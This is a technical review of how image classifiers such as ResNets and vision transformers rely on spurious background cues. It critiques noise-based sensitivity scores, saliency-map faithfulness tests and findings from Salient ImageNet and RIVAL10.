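If K is 100, then 100 irrelevant inputs receive half the weight, and 10,000 receive 99% of it. The model can average many noisy copies until the noise cancels out, so adding noise doesn't force it to ignore them. This may also apply to photographs, which have tens of thousands of pixels, with neighbouring ones often repeating the same information, although background pixels are not exact copies of the label and a ResNet-50 is not linear. A model that averaged background pixels in this way would do well with noise on the background and still fail if the background changed.

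The same paper explains the penalty's small effect differently. A penalty on gradients makes a network insensitive to small changes at each training image, but the network's output can still vary between those images unless the whole function is very smooth. The penalty may therefore be a weak way to reduce reliance. If so, its gain of 2.4 points is little evidence of whether the larger gain from noise is real.

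Testing the trained networks on photographs without added noise would be more informative. Heo and colleagues did this for noise training, but they used small convolutional networks and a different task, distinguishing cancerous from non-cancerous skin lesions. About half the non-cancerous photographs show a coloured patch on the skin, and an ordinary network learns to use it. That network correctly classifies 96.5% of non-cancerous lesions with a patch and 55.9% of those without one. Training with random noise on the patch raised accuracy on non-cancerous lesions without a patch to 62.3%, but lowered accuracy on cancerous lesions from 79.6% to 71.0%. Accuracy on the worst group in each run hardly changed, from 55.9% with ordinary training to 55.2% with noise training.

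Noise training did better on photographs of plant leaves, where the network was supposed to ignore the background. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes rose from 54.8% to 64.5%. But a constant colour replaced the background in the test images, so they were not natural photographs either, and missingness bias could have affected the result.

Heo and colleagues had more success when they replaced random noise with worst-case perturbations, the changes to the marked region that increase the error most. On skin lesions, this raised worst-group accuracy to 64.4%, and adding the gradient penalty raised it to 67.5%. The penalty alone reached 60.2%. On six classes of Salient ImageNet, the methods had the same order by relative sensitivity score: ordinary training lowest, then the penalty, then worst-case perturbations, then both together. This is some evidence that a better noise score can accompany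 less reliance on a spurious cue in real photographs, but it covers only four training methods, and the two tasks used different networks. The main comparison also omits random noise combined with the gradient penalty, the version that raised core accuracy to 63.9%.

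## Whether saliency maps show what a model relies on

Noise, grey paint and other fillers change the image, and each can cause its own errors. A saliency map seems to avoid this problem, because a researcher can compute it from an unaltered photograph and check whether it highlights the duck or the water.

Heat maps serve two purposes in this research. The activation maps that supply Salient ImageNet's masks only have to show where a visual attribute is. In RIVAL10, Moayeri and colleagues also computed a map from each tested network and measured how much it overlapped with the object, as a second indication of reliance. These maps have to show what the network's output depends on, which is a stricter requirement.

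### Faithful maps and plausible maps

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a saliency map marks what the model's output depends on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes an ideal map as one that identifies every region that substantially influences the output and no others. A map is *plausible* if it looks right to a person, which usually means that it covers the object. If a network recognises ducks by the water, a faithful map marks the water, which looks wrong to a person who expects it to mark the duck. A map that outlines the duck would be plausible but misleading.

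A saliency map's appearance is a poor guide to how faithfully it shows what the model relies on. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces images strikingly similar to some popular saliency maps. In *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), a study of recognising trees by their bark, GradCAM++ gave sharper maps than the older GradCAM but was less faithful on every measure.

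Researchers usually measure faithfulness by removing the pixels that a map ranks highest and seeing how quickly the class score falls. In the bark study, the average score during deletion was 0.298 when pixels were removed by GradCAM ranking and 0.342 when they were removed at random, so GradCAM was only slightly better. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that such results depend on the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether the score is for the predicted class or the true one. Missingness bias can also affect these tests, so a map that does well on them is not a fully independent check on a masking test.

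How well a saliency map overlaps with the object is a different property from how faithfully it shows what the network relies on. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) introduces a saliency method that beat GradCAM and two of its relatives in deletion tests on photographs of birds and pets, but one of those relatives, Score-CAM, had the best overlap with the animals' outlines. If a network needs only a small part of an animal to recognise it, a faithful map covers only that part.

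### How GradCAM works

GradCAM usually works on a network's last convolutional layer, where each neuron v has a coarse map of responses, B_v. It takes the score y of one class and computes its gradient with respect to every value in every map, which is how fast the score would rise if that value rose slightly. It averages each neuron's gradients over all cells to get a single weight for that neuron:

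α_v = average over all cells (i, j) of ∂y / ∂B_v(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

GradCAM(i, j) = max(0, Σ α_v × B_v(i, j)), summed over all neurons v

Suppose a feather detector has a weight of 2 and a water detector a weight of 1. A cell where only the feather detector responds, at 0.5, gets a value of 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, and a cell where only the water detector responds, at 0.4, gets 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. Enlarged to the size of the photograph, the map is bright over the bird and fainter over the water.

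A ResNet-50 averages each neuron's map over its 49 cells before applying the class weight, w_v. The gradient is therefore w_v/49 at every cell, so GradCAM loses no information by averaging it. Before rescaling, each positive value in the GradCAM map equals what that cell adds to the class score. GradCAM is thus exact for the last step of a ResNet-50, but it doesn't show which pixels caused the response in each cell. It also describes only one class's score, while the prediction depends on which class scores highest.

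### Regions that the network cannot use

Other architectures can treat the same response differently in different cells, and then a single weight per neuron can be misleading. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that necessarily treats cells differently. They modified VGG16, an older convolutional network. In their version, the last convolutional maps have 14 by 14 cells, and all the weights applied to the bottom nine rows are permanently set to zero. As a result, the lowest 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, can't affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this change.

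The researchers made two sets of 100 images, each image with one animal in this dead zone and another of the same class above it. They scored each saliency map by dividing its L2 norm inside the dead zone by its L2 norm over the whole image. A faithful map would score 0%, and a uniform one would score 49%. GradCAM averaged 22.7% on one set and 21.6% on the other. GradCAM++ scored about 29% on both, and EigenCAM scored over 50%, worse than a uniform map.

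GradCAM makes this error because it gives each detector a single weight for the whole image. If a fur detector's response in the upper rows raises the class score, the detector gets a positive weight, and GradCAM also highlights fur in the rows that the network ignores. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each response by the gradient at its own cell, scored exactly 0%. In the last layer of a ResNet-50, each detector's gradient is the same in every cell, so the two methods give the same map and this particular failure shouldn't affect GradCAM there. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave ResNets to future work.

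Their network also shows why a response in one cell need not come from the pixels beneath it. The later layers read only the top five rows of cells, which lie over the top 80 rows of pixels, yet pixels down to row 170 can affect the output. Each 3 by 3 convolution lets a cell draw on its immediate neighbours, and every halving of the map's resolution doubles the distance to those neighbours. VGG16 has two, two, three, three and three convolutions at five successive resolutions, so information can travel

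2×1 + 2×2 + 3×4 + 3×8 + 3×16 = 90 pixels

beyond the edge of a cell. HiResCAM leaves everything below row 88 blank, and so misses 82 rows of pixels that can influence the prediction.

The masks in Salient ImageNet could have the same problem. A neuron's activation map could be bright over a duck because of the water beside it, so noise meant for the water would land on the duck. Large displacements are probably uncommon, since distant pixels tend to have little effect on a neuron's response. Researchers could check by altering the pixels under the map's brightest cells, then separately altering nearby pixels, and comparing how much the neuron's response changes.

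### The dispute over randomization checks

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks on whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. The parameter check replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the map at each step. The label check trains the same architecture on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a normally trained network. If the map depends on what the network has learned, it should change a great deal in both checks.

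Plain gradient maps and GradCAM passed, because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the GradCAM map, also hardly changed. But GradCAM's result depends partly on how similarity is measured. Under the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how alike two images look, GradCAM maps from an ImageNet network stayed about as similar to the originals as maps from the two methods that failed.

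In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that a saliency method can fail a sanity check because of the task. When a photograph contains one centred object, even an untrained network may respond mostly to that object, so its map will resemble the trained network's map. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on pairs of pictures in which only one determined the label, such as an espresso next to a baboon. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained one.

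In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients at identifying regions whose blurring lowered the class score, although it did worse on the parameter check. They give two reasons for the conflict. First, maps of random noise do extremely well on the check because two such maps never look alike, so noisy methods have an advantage. Second, randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake's surface, the surface can't affect the output whatever the upper layers are, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomization.

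Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) add, in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, that when a method multiplies the gradient by the image, it copies the image's structure into the map, whatever the model's weights are.

The critics accept that a map should depend on the network, but they mostly object to using the checks to rank or reject methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. GradCAM illustrates why they are not sufficient, since it passed them and still highlighted the dead zone.

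### Cues that the user does not suspect

A reliance test is easier to judge when researchers know in advance what the network relies on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore added a cue to the training images of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background, and the tasks used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to images of other classes switched the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. They counted a network as normal if its predictions switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

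They then compared saliency maps of tagged images with the map that would be correct for a network that uses only the tag. The table gives the SSIM between the two, where 1 is a perfect match. A useful method should score much higher for the networks that rely on the tag than for normal ones.

| Method | Hand X-rays, relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
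| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, a map that highlights the tag is almost no evidence of whether the network uses it. The difference is clearer on the hand X-rays, but the maps of normal networks still highlight the tag to some extent. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. The researchers did not test GradCAM.

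Someone who does not suspect a tag may look only at images without one. On such images, the SSIM between maps from networks that relied on the tag and maps from normal networks was 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except Guided Backpropagation. The paper's scale treats values up to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps differed, but someone inspecting a single network has no normal network to compare it with.

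In the 2022 study, 200 participants also rated, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a network that relied on a spurious cue, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about such cues. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. The median was 2 only among warned participants who used TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to concepts chosen by the user.

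Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the maps contain more information than people can see. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their heat maps. On networks not used in its training, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time for one set of simple shapes and at least 98% for another. It often succeeded even with maps of images that lacked the cue and belonged to other classes. However, it was trained on networks with the same planted cue, so this does not show that anyone could find a cue they hadn't thought of.

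### Similar maps and very different noise scores

For RIVAL10, Moayeri and colleagues counted a pixel as salient if its GradCAM value was at least half the maximum, and compared the salient region with the hand-drawn object mask. The average overlap was similar across groups of networks, although their relative sensitivity scores in the noise test differed widely. Robust ResNets had the lowest sensitivity scores, yet their maps aligned well with the objects. Standard vision transformers tended to align less well, despite high sensitivity scores. The two methods gave more consistent results for classes, as both suggested heavy use of backgrounds for ships and birds.

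Some of the disagreement may come from the overlap measure. Suppose a bird fills 40% of a photograph and a network uses only the bird's head, which fills 5%. A faithful map would have an overlap with the bird of 5/40, or 0.125. A map that covers the whole bird and an equal area of background would score 40/80, or 0.5, although half of the map lies outside the bird. The published formula also divides the shared area by the sum of the two areas, whereas the standard measure divides by their union. If the code did the same, standard overlaps of 0.4 and 0.6 would be reported as 0.29 and 0.38, and differences between networks would look smaller than they are.

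Moayeri and colleagues take the result to mean that saliency maps may be incomplete, which is quite possible. If cells over a bird also respond to the twigs beside it, GradCAM marks the bird, so two networks can have the same map even though only one depends on the twigs. The robust ResNets also score low on Neuhaus and colleagues' noise-free photographs, which suggests that they do rely more on backgrounds, although the way those photographs were chosen weakens this evidence.

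The noise scores may also create false differences. In the toy network described earlier, GradCAM correctly marks exactly the cells that contain the duck, yet the network fails the noise test. Robust ResNets may have a milder form of this problem, since grey backgrounds seemed to disrupt their features too.

Both effects could be present at once, and the RIVAL10 results can't separate them. Researchers could separate them by training ResNets and transformers on images with a planted background cue that predicts the class to varying degrees, and measuring each network's true reliance on the cue by adding or removing it. They could then check whether the GradCAM overlaps or the noise scores rank the networks correctly by that reliance.

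Saliency maps and noise tests agree in one recent case. *Saliency-R1* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images and was trained with a reward for saliency maps that align with the relevant region. This model lost more accuracy than the base model when noise covered the foreground, and less when noise covered the background. A general change in noise tolerance would have moved both losses in the same direction. Differences in architecture can't explain the result either, because the two are versions of the same model.

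### Background patches that store information about the whole image

Vision transformers offer another kind of heat map, the *attention map*. Their prediction usually comes from a special class token, and the map shows how much weight this token gives to each patch of the image. Strong attention to a patch of sky may not mean that the network relies on the sky.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) gives a different explanation. In DINOv2, a large transformer trained without labels, about 2% of the patch tokens have values roughly ten times larger than the rest. These outliers mostly appear in uniform background areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. The researchers trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what the tokens contain.

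| What the classifier predicts from one token | Ordinary token (%) | Outlier token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The token's position in the image | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet class | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Aircraft model | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Bird species | 18.6 | 84.9 |

An outlier token has lost much of the information about its own patch and gained information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network reuses patches with little content to store information. A token from a patch of sky may therefore carry information about a bird's beak, so attention to it doesn't necessarily mean that the network relies on the sky.

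They also trained transformers with a few extra tokens, or *registers*, that don't correspond to any image patch. The outliers disappeared, and ImageNet accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly in most comparisons. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons and redirects their output to an extra token without retraining. The modified models performed comparably to models trained with registers, which supports the view that the background patches were only a convenient place to store information.

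Registers make attention maps smoother, but not necessarily faithful. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that the class token may then take its information from the registers. If so, the class token's attention to the patches would show only part of what the prediction depends on.

Later work has also complicated the original account. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that outliers in the largest DINOv2 model favour areas with redundant information. But it also found outliers in some small models and, in another DINOv2 model, patches that attract strong attention without unusually large values. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) links outlier tokens more to structure and texture, and register tokens more to high-level concepts.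 What the outliers store may therefore vary between models.

GradCAM uses gradients as well as activations, so these results don't directly apply to the RIVAL10 maps. Still, Darcet and colleagues saw outliers in an open version of CLIP, and CLIP transformers had consistently low alignment in RIVAL10. Information stored in such outliers could be one reason these transformers' maps spread into the background.

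### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Even an unreliable map can suggest what to test. Moayeri and colleagues noticed the water and twig cues when they sorted photographs by how salient the object was relative to its background, lowest first. They also noticed bird feeders in this list, and Neuhaus and colleagues later confirmed that cue with photographs that contain no hummingbird. Such a test would have exposed the mistake if a map had suggested a cue that the network ignores.

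Adebayo and colleagues (2022) similarly advise anyone who suspects a visible cue to compute maps on images that contain it, for the class associated with that cue. Maps from normal networks can highlight the same cue, so a positive result still needs to be followed by a test that changes the cue itself. Maps are less helpful for cues such as blur or lighting, which a person may not recognise in a heat map.

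*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of breast X-rays, tests these questions separately. One control uses a simple filter that marks small bright spots without any classifier, to measure how much of a result comes from the image alone. Another uses networks with random weights. To measure faithfulness, the study removes pixels twice, once starting with the most salient and once with the least salient, and compares how far the classifier's score falls.

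The researchers separately test whether the classifier uses the lesion. They fill in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and measure how much the score drops, then subtract the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. This removes much of the effect that filling in any region of that shape would have. A noise test could use the same control by adding noise to the water around a duck and, for comparison, to a region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the background.

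## How the score is computed and how it can reorder models

A matched control region, like the one in the breast X-ray study, helps show whether a single network uses a cue. Ranking networks is harder because some tolerate noise much better than others, wherever in the image it is added. The relative sensitivity score is meant to correct for this. Moayeri and colleagues introduced it with RIVAL10, and Singla and colleagues adapted it for their 42 networks.

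### What the score divides by

A network that tolerates noise well has only a small gap between core and spurious accuracy, so the score is the gap divided by the largest gap possible at the same average accuracy.

Let C be core accuracy (noise on the background), S spurious accuracy (noise on the object) and ā their mean. For a given ā, C + S is fixed at 2ā, so the gap C − S is largest when C reaches 1 or S reaches 0.

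- If ā is 0.5 or more, C can reach 1. S is then 2ā − 1, and the gap is 2(1 − ā).
- If ā is 0.5 or less, S can reach 0. C is then 2ā, and the gap is 2ā.

One formula covers both cases:

score = (C − S) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. A network with accuracies of 98% under background noise and 94% under object noise has a gap of 4 points out of a possible 8, so it scores 0.5. A network with accuracies of 80% and 40% has a gap of 40 points out of a possible 80, so it also scores 0.5.

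When ā is above 0.5, the denominator equals the two error rates added together. If E_C and E_S are the error rates with noise on the background and on the object, then

score = (E_S − E_C) / (E_S + E_C)

A score of 0.5 therefore means three times as many errors with noise on the object as with noise on the background (6% against 2% in the first example, 60% against 20% in the second). When ā is below 0.5, the denominator is C + S, so the score compares correct answers instead of errors.

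### The ranking of 42 networks

Singla and colleagues report an average score of 0.23 for transformers and 0.41 for convolutional networks at a noise strength of σ = 0.25, and conclude that transformers are more sensitive to spurious features. A plain average over the 20 transformers in their results gives 0.24. The two zero-shot CLIP transformers score lowest, at 0.14 and 0.12.

The table gives the accuracies behind some of these scores. "Background" means everything outside the widened core mask, and ε is the size of the perturbations used in adversarial training. The last column, which the next part explains, is a recalculation from the published accuracies and does not appear in the paper.

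| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Points lost, noise on background | Points lost, noise on object | Published score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-S (transformer) | 93.58 | 0.46 | 4.36 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 95.76 | 1.13 | 4.14 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| ViT-T (transformer) | 61.06 | 24.25 | 49.33 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 73.08 | 7.67 | 17.25 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
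| ResNet-50 | 92.22 | 7.75 | 34.64 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Robust ResNet-50 (ε = 3) | 81.98 | 5.08 | 25.72 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.18 | −3.98 | 4.85 | 0.33 | 10.0 |

ViT-T loses more accuracy to background noise than any of the other 41 networks, yet it has the fourth-highest score. This is because the score is relative, and ViT-T loses even more accuracy when the noise is on the object. Swin-S loses less than half a point to background noise but ranks 31st. Someone choosing a network that keeps working when the background changes could easily misread the ranking.

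### Errors that were there before the noise

Swin-S misclassifies 6.42% of the photographs without noise and 6.88% with noise on the background, so nearly all of the errors that count against it in the score have nothing to do with the noise. ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.78% without noise and 15.53% with it, so about half of the errors in its score come from the noise.

The cause is the ceiling of 1. The formula compares each network's gap with the gap it would have if it classified every photograph correctly despite a noisy background, which few networks manage even on clean photographs. An obvious alternative is to use the network's clean accuracy, A, as the ceiling:

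rescaled score = (C − S) / (2 min(ā, A − ā))

If ā is more than half of A, the rescaled score compares losses in accuracy instead of error rates. Swin-S loses 4.36 points of accuracy from noise on the object and 0.46 from noise on the background, so its rescaled score is (4.36 − 0.46) / (4.36 + 0.46) = 0.81.

The new ceiling changes the order considerably. Swin-S and DeiT-B had the same published score but now differ by 0.24, with ResNet-50 between them. The ceiling does not affect ViT-T's score, because its average under noise is less than half its clean accuracy. Its score stays at 0.52, but its rank falls from highest in the table to second lowest.

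Rescaling moves the robust ResNet-50 from well below the standard one to slightly above it. This affects another of Singla and colleagues' findings, that adversarial training lowers the average score of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. Those averages match two standard networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and four robust versions of them. The two versions trained with ε = 1 score 0.42 and 0.48, no lower than the standard networks' 0.42 and 0.46, so the whole fall comes from the two trained with ε = 3, which also make the most errors on clean photographs. After rescaling, the averages are nearly equal, at 0.66 for the standard networks and 0.64 for the robust ones.

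The comparison between architectures holds up better. Transformers have a lower median score than convolutional networks both as published (0.21 versus 0.43) and after rescaling (0.56 versus 0.65), although rescaling shrinks the gap by more than half.

Rescaling nearly removes the score differences among eight transformers that were trained with labels and use patches of 16 by 16 pixels (ViT-S, ViT-B and all the DeiT and ConViT models). Their published scores range from 0.17 to 0.31, but their rescaled scores lie between 0.53 and 0.58. Each model loses 3.2 to 3.8 times as much accuracy from noise on the object as from noise on the background. The published scores differ mainly because the models differ in how large these losses are relative to the errors they already make.

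### Where the alternative breaks

EfficientNet-B4 classifies 87.18% of clean photographs correctly and 91.16% of those with a noisy background. Its average accuracy under noise is 86.74%, only 0.44 points below its clean accuracy, so the rescaled score is 8.84 / 0.88, or about 10, although the score should never exceed 1. Wide ResNet-50, ResNet-34 and ResNeXt-50 also gain accuracy from background noise, and their rescaled scores are 1.05, 1.02 and 1.47.

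The results for these four networks support using the published formula. Clean accuracy is not a true ceiling if noise can correct mistakes, but no network can exceed 100%. The published formula is also steadier when losses are small. If Swin-S had lost 1 point from background noise instead of 0.46, its rescaled score would have dropped from 0.81 to 0.63, but its published score would have dropped only from 0.22 to 0.18.

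Neither formula is correct in all cases. The published score mixes the effect of the noise with mistakes the network makes anyway. The rescaled score leaves those mistakes out but becomes unstable or meaningless when the losses are close to zero. If a ranking of models depends on which score is used, it is weak evidence about their reliance on spurious features.

Clean accuracy may also depend on how the images were prepared for the test. Singla and colleagues took nearly all their supervised networks from timm, a public library of trained models, where networks with the same architecture can need different image preparation. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k*, for example, covers one set of ResNet-50 weights, trained on 224-pixel images and tested on 288-pixel ones, and its sample code loads the resizing and colour scaling meant for that network. The masks in Salient ImageNet-1M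 fit photographs after one standard resizing and crop. If every network received the same photographs, some may have lost accuracy because the format did not suit them. That could be why EfficientNet-B4 does worse on clean photographs than the smaller EfficientNet-B0 (87.18% against 89.52%), and why ViT-T reaches only 61.06%.

### The order can change with the strength of the noise

Singla and colleagues used σ = 0.25 throughout, which is close to the second weakest (60/255) of the seven strengths that Moayeri and colleagues used in RIVAL10, which ranged from 30/255 to 210/255. The choice matters because transformers' scores in RIVAL10 rise with the noise and are high at the strongest levels, while those of ResNets stay roughly flat. Moayeri and colleagues describe transformers as scoring below ResNets only "sometimes", and only when the noise is weak. The gap that Singla and colleagues found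 might therefore shrink or reverse with stronger noise.

Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers adapt, paying less attention to the background as it becomes more corrupted. This is plausible, since attention weights do depend on the image. But the formula could produce some of the rise by itself. DeiT-S classifies 99.30% of clean RIVAL10 photographs correctly. Suppose that, at every noise strength, it loses three times as much from noise on the object as from noise on the background:

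| Noise | Points lost, background | Points lost, object | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| Strong | 10 | 30 | 0.48 |

Both rows have the same balance between object and background, and the rescaled score would be 0.5 in both. The published score rises because the 0.7% of photographs that the network gets wrong even without noise make up a large part of its errors under weak noise but a tiny part under strong noise. A ResNet that already loses a lot of accuracy under weak noise would show much less of this effect, so its score would stay flatter. Rescaling the RIVAL10 results at each noise strength would show how much of the rise could be due to adaptation.

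*Hard ImageNet* provides a partial check because the scores there are negative. When Moayeri and colleagues raised σ from 0.25 to 0.5, DeiT-S's score fell from −0.19 to −0.35 and ResNet-50's from −0.18 to −0.27. If transformers generally relied more on the object under strong noise, DeiT-S's score should have risen. Its fall is consistent with how the score is computed, since stronger noise moves both positive and negative scores further from zero. However, the objects in *Hard ImageNet* are unusually small, so transformers might still shift their reliance towards the object in photographs like those of RIVAL10.

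Whether a remedy seems to work can also depend on the strength of the noise. Moayeri and colleagues retrained the final layers of the same two networks with the noise and gradient penalty of *Core Risk Minimization*. ResNet-50's score improved from −0.18 to −0.08 at σ = 0.25 but stayed at −0.27 at σ = 0.5.

### Photographs the networks had already seen

Most of the 42 networks had trained on the test photographs in Salient ImageNet-1M, which come from ImageNet's training set. The zero-shot CLIP networks were trained without ImageNet labels, although their captioned training images may have included some of the same photographs.

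Training on a photograph usually makes a network more likely to classify it correctly. The four CLIP networks get between 68.71% and 76.62% of the clean photographs right, while all the others except ViT-T get more than 80%. This lower accuracy reduces the CLIP networks' published scores. For CLIP ViT-B/32, errors on clean photographs make up two thirds of the denominator, and leaving them out raises its score from 0.12 to 0.38.

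Even so, 0.38 is the lowest rescaled score of all 42 networks, and CLIP ViT-B/16 has the third lowest, at 0.42. Moayeri and colleagues made a fairer comparison on RIVAL10 by giving every network a new final layer trained on labelled RIVAL10 photographs. CLIP ViT-B/16 reached 99.17% accuracy on clean photographs, but CLIP training still seemed to lower the scores of both transformers and ResNets. Weaker ImageNet accuracy therefore can't fully explain the low scores of CLIP transformers. Singla and colleagues conjecture that CLIP's use of text adds another source of spurious cues, but they did not test this.

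Having trained on a photograph could affect a network's scores in other ways that rescaling cannot remove. The network may be so confident about the photograph that it stays correct under noise in any region. Or it may have memorised the photograph by an incidental detail of the background, which noise would hide. Either effect would be weaker or absent in CLIP.

Moayeri and colleagues defend the overlap in RIVAL10 by saying that they study what information networks use. That is reasonable for a single network, but it doesn't help much when comparing networks if only some have seen the photographs. In *Hard ImageNet*, published later the same year, they avoided RIVAL10's test split because it contains ImageNet training photographs, and used only photographs from ImageNet's validation set. Salient ImageNet-1M could also use only validation photographs, since the annotating model can produce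 activation maps for any photograph.

### Two ResNet-50s with different scores

For *Core Risk Minimization*, Singla and colleagues trained a second ResNet-50 as a baseline for their training method. It scores 0.62, while the standard ResNet-50 from timm scores 0.46. The two networks have the same architecture, but their scores differ by 0.16, almost as much as the 0.18 difference between the averages for transformers and convolutional networks.

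They differ in several other ways. Singla and colleagues trained their network for only 15 passes through the data and kept the test photographs out of its training set. They also used no *augmentation*, the usual practice of randomly altering training images, for instance by cropping them in different places. Random cropping was not possible in this version of the dataset because the masks fitted only the central crop.

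Singla and colleagues suspect that augmentation may partly explain transformers' low scores. Many transformers, including DeiT, ConViT and Swin, train with heavy augmentation, and some modern methods can damage the object in a training photograph, so a network might learn to depend more on the surroundings. The ResNet-50 trained without augmentation scored higher, which fits this idea, but shorter training or unfamiliar test photographs could also explain the difference. Singla and colleagues say the idea needs detailed experiments.

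The formula also scores the two networks on different bases. The baseline's core accuracy is 52.0% and its spurious accuracy is 12.1%, so its average is below 0.5 and its score is based on correct answers. The standard ResNet-50 averages 0.71, so its score is based on errors. If the baseline were also scored on errors, it would get 0.29 instead of 0.62. With clean accuracy as the ceiling, the two networks score 0.62 and 0.63, so the apparent effect of the training recipe disappears.

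On RIVAL10, DeiT models score much lower than ViT models, and Moayeri and colleagues suggest that DeiT's heavy augmentation made it more sensitive to backgrounds. But DeiT trained only on ImageNet, while ViT also trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k, so the extra data could explain the gap. DeiT-S also scores below ViT-S in Singla and colleagues' results (0.20 against 0.31), but rescaling reverses the order (0.58 against 0.53).

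The clearest way to separate the effects of architecture and training is to compare networks trained by the same method, which Singla and colleagues' results allow for three methods. Two of these, DINO and MoCo-v3, train a network without labels, and a final layer is then trained to recognize the classes.

| Training method | Transformers, published | ResNets, published | Transformers, rescaled | ResNets, rescaled |
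|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| MoCo-v3 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| CLIP | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

By the published score, the gap between transformers and ResNets is absent for DINO and MoCo-v3 and remains only for CLIP. Singla and colleagues note this and say the conflicting effects of training without labels suggest that more factors are involved. Each row has only two transformers and one or two ResNets, so small differences mean little. Still, a general claim that transformers rely more on spurious features should hold when the training is the same, and the score used to support that claim shows this for only one of the three methods.

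### How far the two datasets agree

Larger networks tolerate noise better, so Moayeri and colleagues included a network of about 23 million parameters for every type except CLIP transformers, and found the same trends among these networks alone. They accept that the networks were trained on different datasets, but argue that training data, like architecture, is part of what defines a network. That argument is reasonable for describing particular networks, but not for explaining their scores by architecture.

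The score is calculated from error rates, which differ widely even though every network classifies more than 90% of clean RIVAL10 photographs correctly. Moayeri and colleagues also cite this high accuracy as a reason that no network has a large disadvantage, but the standard ResNet-50 has an error rate of 0.9% and the robust one 6.2%. If both lost 10 points of accuracy from background noise and 30 from noise on the object, the standard network would score 0.48 and the robust one 0.38. The two types with the lowest scores in RIVAL10, robust ResNets and SimCLR, also have the lowest clean accuracy. Clean accuracy probably explains only part of their low scores, because Moayeri and colleagues describe the robust networks' scores as much lower, and its effect shrinks as the noise gets stronger.

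Singla and colleagues' main reply is that their results agree with those from RIVAL10. They write that in both datasets, transformers and robust ResNets are less sensitive to the object than standard ResNets. They consider their own evidence stronger because it covers 985 classes and 42 networks, and because they tested the networks unchanged. RIVAL10 requires fitting a new final layer, which changes how much weight each feature has, and a network that only has to recognise a "bird" may drop features it would need to recognise a goldfinch.

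People drew RIVAL10's masks by hand, so a trend that appears in both datasets is unlikely to come from the coarse activation maps or the choice of annotating model. The agreement is not evidence against a flaw in the score, because both studies use the same formula and add Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs.

The results on the two datasets also agree less closely than the summary suggests. For transformers, the RIVAL10 results support the claim only sometimes, and only under weak noise. For robust ResNets, the effect of ε, the size of the training perturbations, differs between the datasets. In RIVAL10, ε makes little difference, and robust networks score far below standard ones regardless. In Salient ImageNet-1M, the networks trained with ε = 1 score no lower than standard ones.

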